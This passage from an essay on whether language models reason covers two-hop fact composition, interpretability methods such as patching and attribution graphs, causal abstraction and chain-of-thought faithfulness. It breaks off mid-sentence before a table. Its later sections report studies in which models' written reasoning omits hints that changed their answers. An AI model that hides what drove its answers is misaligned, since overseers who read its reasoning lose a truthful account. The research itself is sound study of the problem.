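Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, studied this weakness at combining new facts. They invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts like these in separate documents, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 other couples, the training included the combined question and its answer, so the models had many examples of the task.

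All four models could recall each fact separately. They usually got the combined question right if they were allowed to write down first that Russ's spouse is Hay. When they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance, except that Llama 3 did better if the two facts had been in the same training document or were both in the prompt.

The order in which the models stored the facts doesn't seem to fully explain the failure. A network can't use a fact from an early layer if it needs the result of a later one, but if that were the only problem, about half the pairs should have been in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced the first fact into earlier layers than the second, and this didn't help. They suspect that training on the first fact produces a representation of Hay suited to writing the word "Hay", while looking up her birthplace requires one suited to reading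 it. Writing the name down would turn the first representation into the second.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, provide some support for this idea. They designed networks that process a question twice and, in between, convert the intermediate name into the form it would have as an input word. When training rewarded only the final answer, two of the three versions combined facts almost perfectly, even through names that had never linked two facts in training. But when one of these networks had to predict every token, as ordinary language models do, its accuracy at combining facts rose and then declined, although it could still recall both facts.

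In another experiment by Balesni and colleagues, only one of the facts needed for each answer was new. They taught Llama 3 that Scala is the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, a fictional person, then asked who created her favourite language. The model had learned in its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. It answered questions like this correctly about 20 percent of the time without writing anything first. It recalled the older facts only about 65 percent of the time, so it combined them with the new ones in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

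*ImplicitHop* (2026) finds the same contrast in much larger models. With written reasoning switched off, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron combined up to three facts from the prompt with at least 94 percent accuracy. When they had to combine facts from memory, their accuracy was 37 to 64 percent with two facts and at most 12 percent with four, although they could recall each fact separately.

### Four conditions for a belief

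Whether the model "believes" that cakes bake at 450°F depends on what counts as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal state should meet before we treat it as a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

The first condition is accuracy, which requires the state to mark most true claims as true on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. This applies to how the model represents truth in general, so one false fact about cakes doesn't violate it. Accuracy alone is also not enough. An earlier probe scored over 80 percent on a set of common facts, but its score fell to between 40 and 60 percent when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not". The probe had found something that correlated with truth only in simple sentences.

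The second condition, coherence, requires the state to conform to logic and to assign the same truth value to different wordings of the same claim. The reversal results may not violate this condition. Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model could produce Daphne's name. If they had asked whether the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington, the question would have contained her name, and the model might have said yes. A model that accepts a claim in both orders but can recall it in only one has a poor memory, not contradictory beliefs. The model that used the cube law of gravity in one task and rejected it in another is a better example of incoherence.

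The third condition, uniformity, requires the model to represent truth the same way across subjects. The ordinary probe in the cake study was trained on general knowledge and still classified most of the implanted facts as true, which shows some uniformity. But the stricter probe could distinguish the less plausible implanted facts from true ones.

The last condition is use, meaning that the model's output should depend on the state as a person's actions depend on her beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's state for "Umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood, then asking what to take out in the rain. If the model recommends a newspaper, that is evidence of use. In the cake study, the oven software shows that the training affected the model's behaviour, but not that the state the probe read was responsible. To test that, researchers would have to push the state back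 towards 350°F and see whether the software changed. A model can have information and make little use of it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models could represent new meanings defined in a prompt but still struggled to apply them in simple tasks.

Herrmann and Levinstein set no condition on how beliefs should change during training, so the failure of one update to spread does not by itself disqualify a model. But if the finished model's answers place the Louvre in London and set the museum's clocks to Paris time, that conflict counts against coherence, regardless of how it arose.

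### No role, or a narrow one

A model that can work out the birthplace of Russ's spouse from two sentences in the prompt has some grasp of what follows from "is married to". This makes it hard to believe that the words themselves have no inferential role for the model, as a sceptic might conclude from the failures. But the model often can't use the same claim as a premise when the claim is in its weights rather than in the prompt.

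On Brandom's version of inferentialism, a sentence means the same thing even if a speaker misses some of the conclusions that follow from it, because she is committed to them anyway. But missing one counts against her understanding of the sentence, and missing nearly all of them would count heavily against it. A model that can connect a director with a film only when the question starts from the director has missed one of the easiest conclusions to draw.

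We can distinguish a narrow role from no role because they lead to different predictions. A model that had learned only a sequence of words should handle new wordings of the fact and nothing else. Taken alone, the results for Daphne Barrington and for Russ and Hay fit that description. But a model that had learned only the sentence about Nadia and Scala would be no more likely to name Martin Odersky than anyone else, and one that had learned only a list of distances would not associate City 50337 with French food. The models gave both kinds of answer far more often than expected by chance. In each case, the new fact was about something covered extensively in the model's earlier training data, so the model could draw on connections it had already learned.

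## From Dallas to Texas to Austin: intervening on steps inside the model

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person could work this out in two steps, since Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin. But "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" occur together in a great deal of text, so a model could go straight from the prompt to the answer without representing Texas. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that it uses both routes at once.

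### Ablation and patching

To show that a model uses a state for Texas, one has to change that state. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) define a direct cause as something one could alter to change the effect while holding everything else fixed. A probe can find information that plays no such causal role, just as a good enough instrument might recover a word from the ripples after someone threw block letters into a pond.

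The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. A researcher sets the component's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. She can also keep only the components she thinks produce the answer and average out the rest, to test whether those components are enough on their own. Ablation shows that a component matters but not what it contributes, because the model may need a component that carries none of the information in the answer.

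Patching gives more information because it replaces a state with another one from the same model. For the Dallas question, it takes three runs.

1. Run the model on the question about Dallas and record its internal states.
2. Do the same for a question about the state containing Oakland.
3. Run the Dallas question again, but overwrite the state at one layer and token with the state from the Oakland run, and let the rest of the computation continue.

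If the model now writes "Sacramento", the patched state carried something that distinguishes the two questions. This might have been "California" or the finished answer, "Sacramento". We can test which by changing the Oakland question to ask for the state's largest city, Los Angeles. If the patch carries only "California", the model should still answer the Dallas question with "Sacramento", but if it carries the finished answer, the model should write "Los Angeles".

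### The route to Austin

A large model has too many states for anyone to patch them all and interpret the results. Lindsey and colleagues decided where to intervene by drawing attribution graphs, which map how much each part of a computation contributes to later parts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one.

1. Since a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated jobs, train a substitute for the neurons. It consists of "features", of which only a few are active at a time, and many of them respond to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
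2. Run the substitute on a single prompt. Add a correction wherever it departs from the original model, and copy the original model's pattern of attention. The output now matches exactly.
3. Calculate what each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. Discard the features and links that hardly affect the answer. This typically removes nine features in ten and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour that the graph explains.
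5. Group the remaining features by meaning and label the groups.

The calculation in the third step is simple multiplication and addition. If *a* is a feature's activity and *w* is the weight of its link to a later feature, then

input to the later feature = the sum of *a* × *w* over all the links that lead to it.

For example, suppose three features link to a feature for writing "Austin". The Texas feature has an activity of 4 and a link weight of 0.5, a feature for naming some capital has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.4, and the Dallas feature has an activity of 5 and a weight of 0.1. Multiplying activity by weight for these invented figures gives contributions of 2, 1.2 and 0.5, which total 3.7. The Texas feature supplies 54 percent of that total, and the Dallas feature supplies 14 percent directly.

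In the real graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features. The word "capital" separately activates features that favour naming a capital. These and the Texas features together raise the probability of "Austin". The graph also links Dallas directly to the features for writing "Austin", the kind of association a sceptic would expect.

The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and the model named other state capitals, mainly Albany (34 percent) and Sacramento (33 percent). Suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features largely unchanged. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated features they had found using questions about other places.

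| Features activated in place of Texas | Place in the question they came from | Most likely answer to the Dallas question | Probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | Oakland | Sacramento | 97 |
| **Georgia** | Savannah | Atlanta | 78 |
| **British Columbia** | Vancouver | Victoria | 92 |
| **China** | Shanghai | Beijing | 66 |
| **Byzantine Empire** | Thessaloniki | Constantinople | 93 |

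The prompt always mentioned Dallas, so the changes to the internal states caused the answers to change. This is good evidence that the model's conclusion depended on the internal state representing the premise. The model even named the capital of the Byzantine Empire, which fell in 1453. For the three places outside the United States, however, the researchers had to activate the new features at eight times their normal strength, compared with twice for California and Georgia.

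These successes do not show that the direct link is unimportant. The researchers pushed the Texas features to minus twice their normal level rather than to zero, so the features worked against "Austin" and could have overwhelmed a strong direct link. To measure that link, one would set the Texas features to zero, add nothing in their place, and see how much of the model's preference for "Austin" remained.

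The two routes usually lead to the same answer, but they should lead to different ones if the facts change. Suppose a prompt begins by saying that Texas moved its capital to Houston last year. This can change the last step of the route through Texas, but the direct link still favours "Austin". A model that relied mainly on the direct link would therefore be less robust. The answer that copper conducts electricity could also have two sources at once, and it would then be a mistake to ask which was the real one.

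The method also has serious limits. Ameisen and colleagues tested a substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. Without corrections, its most likely next token matched the original's only half the time. The corrections force a match on the prompt under study, but they have no interpretation themselves, and the substitute may still reach the same output in a different way. Because the method copies the pattern of attention, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why, though researchers have since begun to break attention down into contributions from pairs of features. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. The Dallas case therefore shows that a model can reach an answer through an intermediate step,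 but not how often models do so.

### Counting successful swaps

Five chosen swaps are also a small sample. To test a proposed chain of reasoning more thoroughly, researchers can do many swaps and count how often it predicts the result. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call a swap of this kind an interchange intervention, because it gives part of the network the value it would have had on a different input. Interchange intervention accuracy is then

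number of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer ÷ number of swaps tested.

Suppose we test an imaginary network on four cities. The hypothesis is that it reasons from the city to its state, then from the state to its capital. We take the activations that are supposed to represent Texas, California or Georgia from a run on one city and put them into a run on another. The table gives the network's answers, with the wrong predictions in bold.

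| City in the prompt | State from Dallas run | State from Houston run | State from Oakland run | State from Savannah run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | – | Austin | **Austin** | **Austin** |
| Houston | Austin | – | Sacramento | Atlanta |
| Oakland | Austin | Austin | – | Atlanta |
| Savannah | Austin | Austin | Sacramento | – |

The reasoning predicts 10 of the 12 answers, or 83 percent. Both failures involve prompts about Dallas, which suggests that this network has a direct link from Dallas to "Austin" strong enough to override the swap.

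The score also needs a baseline. A network that ignored the swaps would still get two of the twelve right, because Dallas and Houston are in the same state and swapping one for the other should not change the answer. When a task has only two possible answers, such a network can score 50 percent.

### A circuit for syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for a step that doesn't depend on facts about any particular subject. They gave GPT-2 Medium prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", with letters chosen at random, and measured how strongly the model preferred "C" to "B" as the next word.

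To find the parts of the model responsible for the preference for "C", they replaced the second "B" with a new letter, as in "All A are B. All D are C", so that nothing connected A with C. They then ran the model on this broken prompt, patched in internal states from its run on the intact one, and looked for those that restored the preference.

The resulting circuit, a small set of components that do the task, works in four stages. Early components favour "B" because they repeat the first premise. Others detect that "B" occurs in both premises. An attention head in the middle of the network then suppresses "B", and later heads carry "C" to the end of the prompt. Removing this circuit made the model worse at the task, and keeping it while averaging out the other attention heads restored the original performance. The results were the same when the researchers used numbers instead of letters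 or wrote "Each A is B".

The test is weaker evidence of a general rule for chaining premises than it seems. "Therefore, all A are B" also follows, since it repeats the first premise. The model's preference for "C" is therefore a preference for a new conclusion over a repeated one, and doesn't show that it can tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. A mechanism that suppresses whatever term occurs twice could also easily go wrong. Given "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", it would push the model towards "C", which does not follow. Kim and colleagues compare the circuit to error correction and say that human experts reason differently.

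The researchers also tested the other forms of syllogism that are valid whatever the terms stand for, which made fifteen forms in all. The model's accuracy ranged from 84 percent down to 4 percent, so it had clearly not mastered syllogisms in general. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for the four forms on which the model scored at least 60 percent, so its parts are useful beyond the form in which the researchers found them.

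When words replaced the letters, information the model had learned about the world interfered. Some prompts had only true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal". Others had at least one false premise, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond". The circuit was still necessary for both kinds of prompt, but it was sufficient only when the premises were true, so the model must have used other components when a premise was false.

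Another test changed only the subject. If all people are blond, it makes no difference to the conclusion whether the first premise is about pilots or bakers. Changing the subject had no effect on average with letters, but with words it roughly halved the odds of the right ending over the wrong one. The effect with words varied widely between cases.

Kim and colleagues found similar suppression in several newer models. For three of them, the table gives the percentage of syllogisms of the original form that each completed correctly.

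| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia 410M** | 99 | 40 | 51 |
| **Llama 3.2 1B** | 100 | 81 | 70 |
| **Qwen 2.5 1.5B** | 100 | 99 | 90 |

Llama and Qwen did worse with false premises than with true ones, as one would expect if beliefs interfere with logic. But Pythia did better with false premises than with true ones, and much worse with either than with letters. Something about ordinary words, other than whether Pythia had learned that the premises were true, made it do worse.

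### Whether subject matter should count

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that the content of syllogisms strongly affected people as well as models. Researchers usually treat this effect as a fault and try to remove it. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) lists attempts to do so by adjusting a model's internal states, its prompt or its training. Its own system uses a language model to translate each syllogism into logical formulas. A theorem prover, which has no information about the subject matter, then decides whether the syllogism is valid.

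Some philosophers would approve of the prover's insensitivity to content. Nicholas Shea's test for inference favours formal rules, and Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum similarly explain inference by rules that are built into the thinker and apply to thoughts because of their form.

But this standard would exclude material inferences, such as the one about copper, which Sellars thought were as important to meaning as logical inferences. It seems better to require that subject matter affect a conclusion when, and only when, it is relevant. Someone asked what follows from "All people are blond" should set aside what she knows about hair, but if asked whether pilots are blond, she should use that knowledge to reject the premise.

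The Dallas case is hard to classify as either a formal or a material inference. No formal rule leads from "Dallas" to "Texas", so the model has to supply a fact. Sellars might not have counted it as a material inference either, because Austin is the capital of Texas by historical accident. That fact is more like Goodman's example of the coins in his pocket all being silver than like the law that copper conducts electricity. Lindsey and colleagues describe an example closer to what Sellars had in mind, in which the model was given a patient's symptoms, internally identified possible diagnoses, and used them to choose which further symptoms to ask about.

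A sceptic could also describe the route to Austin as two associations, one from Dallas to Texas and one from Texas to Austin. The swaps do not rule this out, because each region could have its own stored link to its capital. However, the Texas features favoured "Austin" in combination with the features for naming a capital. If they also helped to produce the right governor or time zone when the question asked for one, the model would be using one premise for several conclusions, as a reasoner does. Repeating the swap with those questions could test this.

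Newer models show some signs of separating logical form from content. In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote arguments of the same logical form about different topics and in different languages, and recorded the internal states of Qwen and Llama models after each step. The states clustered mainly by topic. But the changes from one step to the next were more alike in arguments with the same form about unrelated topics than in arguments with different forms about the same topic. This similarity collapsed when the researchers shuffled the statements.

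Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have internalised logic. But recording the changes does not show that the models use them to reach conclusions, so the changes may be a mere regularity. To test whether the models use them, one could copy the change that a premise produces in one argument into the model as it processes another argument of the same form, then check whether it draws the conclusion that the copied premise supports.

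### Fitting an algorithm to a network

All these experiments assume that one can say which internal state corresponds to which step of the reasoning. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a correspondence holds. It treats both the network and the proposed reasoning as causal systems in which one can change a part and see what follows. Let τ translate the network's states into the steps of the reasoning, and let ω translate changes to the network into changes to the reasoning. The correspondence is exact if, for every change *i* that ω covers,

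τ(result of running the network with change *i*) = result of running the reasoning with change ω(*i*).

In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and then following the reasoning.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural way to do this is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. When each object is a 0 or a 1, a small network can do this with four neurons, two for each pair. The neurons for the first pair behave like this:

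| First pair | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rest of the network treats a pair as matching if both of its neurons are at zero. If we swap the two neurons together, the proposed reasoning predicts every answer, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100 percent. But if we copy only neuron 1's value from a run on "0, 1" into a run on "1, 0", both neurons are at zero. The network then treats the pair as matching, even though the objects differed in both runs. Across the sixteen combinations of first pairs, swapping neuron 1 alone gives the predicted answer only eleven times, or 69 percent. A researcher who examined single neurons would wrongly conclude that the network only roughly follows the reasoning.

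Trained networks are harder to interpret than this one. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the task, no group of neurons corresponded to either comparison. The comparisons appeared only after researchers rotated the axes along which they measured a layer's activity. Each comparison then corresponded to a direction across many neurons.

But searching among directions makes it easier to find something that isn't there. Suppose that part of a model's state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for Texas and −1 for California, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in ordinary use, but if it were negative, later layers would make the model write "Sacramento". A researcher swaps in California's value along the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers rise together. This turns (1, 0) into (0, −1), and the model writes "Sacramento". She wrongly concludes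 that the model uses the diagonal to represent the state, when in ordinary use the only number that differs between Texas and California has no effect on the output. Critics of patching call such results interpretability illusions, and researchers still disagree about how much they matter.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that solves a task corresponds exactly to any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input, that each layer can be put into a state leading to any given output, and that the network is big enough for the algorithm's steps. Under these conditions, the translation itself can do the reasoning that the researcher hoped to find in the network. It can identify the input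 from the network's state, look up what the algorithm would have computed, and pick a state that leads to the matching output.

Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a flexible enough translation, they matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and got an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent. They could also match it to small trained models that couldn't do the task.

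The problem resembles that of the pupil who wrote 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, since those numbers fit the doubling rule and endlessly many others. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of it for computers. Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running a word processor, since some pattern in the movements of its molecules would match the program. Many philosophers replied that a real computer must also match the program in what it would do under other conditions. Sutter and colleagues' result suggests that this reply is not enough, because even what a network does under swaps can fit the wrong algorithm if there are no limits on the translation.

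As with rules, the remedy is to restrict which descriptions count, usually by allowing only linear translations, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues found that under this restriction the accuracy roughly matched how well the network had learned the task, as it should. But they admit they can't justify the restriction in general, and some small networks store information in ways that no rotation would reveal. Another proposal is to weigh a translation's accuracy against its complexity, though nobody has settled how.

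Testing the translation on new material seems more promising. Sutter and colleagues' flexible translation failed when they tested it on sentences with new names. If it had matched a real step in the network's computation, it should have worked for any names the network could handle. Deviant translations that fit the new names also exist, so the philosophical problem remains, but a researcher is much less likely to find one by accident.

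The Dallas experiment is more convincing than most. The researchers trained its features to reproduce the neurons' output on ordinary text, not to make swaps between states succeed, and they fixed the groups of features before measuring the effects of changing them. They still chose the groups by hand, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if features chosen this way led to five correct capitals but were unrelated to the places they seem to represent.

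### When the state for Texas would be wrong

The swaps therefore establish a causal route structured like an inference, in which a state that stands in for "It is in Texas" helps to produce "Austin". To call that state a premise, we also have to say what it represents. Geiger and colleagues give three conditions for representation: the state must carry information about something, the system must use that information for its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent what it is about. The Texas features seem to meet the first two.

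The last of these is harder. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Kansas City, meaning the large city in Missouri. The model writes "Topeka", the capital of Kansas. Researchers find that features for Kansas are active, and when they swap in features for Missouri, the model writes "Jefferson City". We would naturally say that the model had the wrong state and then reasoned correctly from it.

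But that description assumes that the features are supposed to track where a city is. They might instead track whichever state the city's name suggests. The two descriptions usually give the same answers, but the second fits the network better for Kansas City, because it doesn't count the Kansas features as a mistake. For any error a network makes, some algorithm includes the error and matches the network exactly, so to say that the network got something wrong, we have to prefer an algorithm that fits it less well.

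Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons for doing so. The algorithm without the error may be simpler and more useful for prediction, or the network may belong to a larger system that treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it. For a language model, that system would include the people who mark "Topeka" wrong during training, so the standard would at first be theirs and not the model's.

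## Written reasoning: whether the answer depends on the stated reasons

Researchers had to work inside the network to find the step from Dallas to Texas, but many current models write such steps down before answering. A model might write "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", and anyone can then change the step by editing the text.

Developers call this text a "chain of thought" and use "reasoning model" for a model trained to write a long one. In training, the model writes some steps and an answer, a program checks the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make responses with correct answers more likely. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that this training typically ignores the quality of the steps, so it reinforces a bad argument that happens to reach the right answer as much as a good one.

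Writing steps down can help because every token the model writes becomes part of its input. Each pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps the model can compute in sequence, but the next pass can build on a result the model has already written down. Millière and Buckner note that this allows models to solve problems that no single pass could solve.

The sentence about Texas may therefore cause the answer, because the network uses the word "Texas" in it when producing later tokens. Or the network may already have worked out internally that Dallas is in Texas, and the sentence reports this without affecting the answer. The sentence may also do neither, since the network could go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" and mention Texas only because people who explain state capitals usually mention the state. When a model explains itself only after answering,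 as in the remark about free electrons in copper, the explanation comes too late to cause the answer, though it may still accurately report how the model reached it.

People also give reasons that they did not act on. Suppose a man buys a car because his neighbour has one like it, but tells his wife he bought it because it uses little fuel. It does use little fuel, and that is a good reason to buy it, but he would have bought it even if it had used twice as much.

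### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives an everyday example of acting on reasons. He wakes up and remembers that it rained in the night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly.

Inference requires more than one belief causing another. Suppose a man's belief that it rained makes him gloomy, and his gloom makes him believe his football team will lose. He has not inferred the second belief from the first. Boghossian excludes such cases with what he calls the Taking Condition, which McHugh and Way (2016) examine in *Against the Taking Condition*. The condition requires a thinker to take his premises to support his conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because of that. The gloomy man fails it because he does not take the rain to support any conclusion about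 football.

The condition leads to a regress if taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing a further premise. Boghossian would then have a third premise, that the first two support the conclusion that the streets are wet. He would also have to take all three to support the conclusion, which would require a fourth premise, and so on.

A second regress concerns what makes such beliefs reasonable. A detective believes that the butler's fingerprints on the weapon support the conclusion that he used it. She presumably bases this belief on a general principle about fingerprints, but applying the principle to this weapon looks like another inference, which would need its own supporting belief. The condition also seems to demand too much of children and animals, who may reason without any idea of support. McHugh and Way report that Boghossian, partly because of these problems,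 concluded that nobody can analyse inference into anything simpler.

Wright (2012) replied that philosophers should drop the condition instead. Its defenders say it explains why it would be odd to infer from a horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no evidence. McHugh and Way answer that a weaker rule explains this just as well. A person who infers must not think her premises fail to support her conclusion, but she may have no view on the matter. She might only treat them as supporting it, by handling them in ways that would be appropriate if they did. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, keeps the word "taking" but argues for an unreflective kind. On the least demanding accounts that Millière and Buckner describe, a language model would reason if general procedures, rather than memorised responses, guided its changes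 of state.

All these accounts agree that a person who infers draws the conclusion because of the premises. The weaker accounts need another way to exclude the gloomy man, and the obvious one is to require that the premises be relevant to the conclusion as well as cause it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) similarly distinguishes the earlier steps that a language model's next step actually depends on from those that would justify it. A model can't meet Boghossian's condition just by writing "this supports that", because it could write those words no matter what produced the answer.

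### Television on an imaginary planet

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that written reasoning can omit what led to the answer. They put misleading cues into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but that the written reasoning never mentioned them.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the steps a model wrote affected its answer. In one problem, 30 percent of Huhulians own a television, and 24 percent of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2 percent. The researchers then changed the 24 to 20 in the model's written reasoning and let it continue. It calculated 6 percent, found that this was not among the choices, and chose 4.67 percent, even though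 the right answer was slightly closer to 6. The question still contained the correct figure, so the mistake in the written reasoning had clearly affected the result.

Lanham and colleagues also cut the steps short and made the model answer at once. On algebra problems like this one, the written steps changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time. On three sets of mostly school-level science questions, they did so less than 10 percent of the time. The model already answered most of those questions correctly without writing anything.

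A model's answer can depend on written steps that do little to improve its accuracy. In a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service examination, the steps raised accuracy only from 42 to 43 percent, but the answers depended on them more than in any other set tested except the algebra questions. Replacing the steps with rows of dots, which gave the model the extra tokens without the content, did not improve accuracy.

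### Hints that go unmentioned

Two years later, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, they added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent.

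Young repeated the test on 498 questions with 12 models whose weights are public, including DeepSeek-R1. The rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The exact figures are uncertain because it is often unclear whether a passage acknowledges a hint. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

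Written reasons may affect a model's answer even when they omit a hint that also influenced it. Suppose a hint favours answer B and the model then writes three chemical arguments for B. The hint may have led the model to write those arguments, which then led it to B. To find out, a researcher would have to keep the hint and change the arguments. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a clearer failure, in which the answer changed to match the hint but the reasoning stayed almost the same, so the reasoning can't explain the change.

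### The thirteenth sentence

Bad reasoning also sometimes affects an answer only because the model later notices that it was bad. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Thought Anchors*, which measures the effect of each sentence a model writes. They asked a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 how many binary digits it takes to write the base-sixteen number 66666.

Each digit in base sixteen corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first worked toward an answer of 5 × 4 = 20. But the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. In its thirteenth sentence, the model switched to converting the number to decimal. It got 419,430, which lies between 2^18 and 2^19 and therefore has 19 binary digits.

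To measure what a sentence contributes, the researchers made the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. Let *q*(*a*) be the share of continuations that end in answer *a* with the original sentence, and *p*(*a*) the share with a different one. The sentence's importance is then

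the sum of *p*(*a*) × ln(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)) over all the answers.

For example, suppose that 80 percent of continuations reach 19 and 20 percent reach 20 with the original sentence, but 30 percent reach 19 and 70 percent reach 20 when another sentence replaces it. The score is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58, compared with zero if the replacement made no difference to the percentages.

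The thirteenth sentence greatly raised the model's chance of reaching 19. Lanham's method of making the model answer at once would not have detected this, because at that point the model had only announced a plan and still had to do the calculation. Across ten hard mathematics problems, sentences that stated plans or doubts mattered more than calculations, probably because the calculations would usually have followed from the plan.

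After reaching 19, the model wrote that this conflicted with its earlier answer of 20, rechecked its arithmetic, and wrote that leading zeros do not count. Bogdan and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to the sentence where it had first proposed checking the earlier answer. This had particularly strong effects on the sentences that noted and resolved the conflict. The model had treated the two answers as incompatible and given one up, and its proposal to check the first answer helped produce the correction.

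However, a low score doesn't prove that an idea played no part. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that when researchers remove a sentence, reasoning models often restate its idea later. It therefore proposes measuring what happens when the idea is missing from the whole text.

### Directions for another maze

If the steps help because they are reasons, steps about the wrong problem should not help. Valmeekam, Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues tested this by training small transformers to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid.

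They used A\*, a standard search method that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of steps from the start and estimated steps to the goal. If a cell is 4 steps from the start, and the goal is 3 cells to the right and 2 up, the sum is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. One program can write out such a search line by line and another can check every line for mistakes, which nobody can do reliably for pages of ordinary English.

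One model learned from mazes and their correct paths alone. A second also learned to write out the search before the path. For a third, the researchers shuffled the searches so that each maze came with the search for a different maze but kept its own correct path. The table gives the percentage of test mazes each model solved.

| What the model learned to write | Mazes like those in training | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
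|---|---|---|---|
| **Path only** | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| **Correct search, then path** | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| **Another maze's search, then path** | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

The model trained on swapped searches never wrote a valid search, but it did about as well as the model trained on correct searches, and better in the caves. Further training that rewarded correct paths raised its score on the first kind of maze to 99.5 percent, compared with 89.6 percent for the other model. In a similar experiment with cave-like training mazes, rewarding correct paths made the model trained on correct searches more accurate, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid search fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

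A search through another maze gives no reason to turn left in this one. So improved performance when a model writes steps is not evidence that the steps work as reasons. The extra tokens may have let the network do computations that the text didn't describe. The rows of dots also gave Lanham's model extra computation but didn't help it, though nobody had trained that model to use them.

The maze results don't show that valid steps are useless. On mazes like those in its training, the model trained on correct searches wrote a valid search before 97.7 percent of its correct paths, and it may well have used them. When the researchers swapped only some of the searches, accuracy first fell, then recovered as they swapped more. One possible explanation is that a model can learn to rely on the text or to work around it, but a mixture of original and swapped searches makes both harder to learn.

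### Problems that need writing

Lanham's algebra results suggested that a model relies more on its written steps when it cannot easily answer without them. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by inserting a mistake into reasoning that had led to a correct answer, then making the model continue from there. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, then gave a wrong answer.

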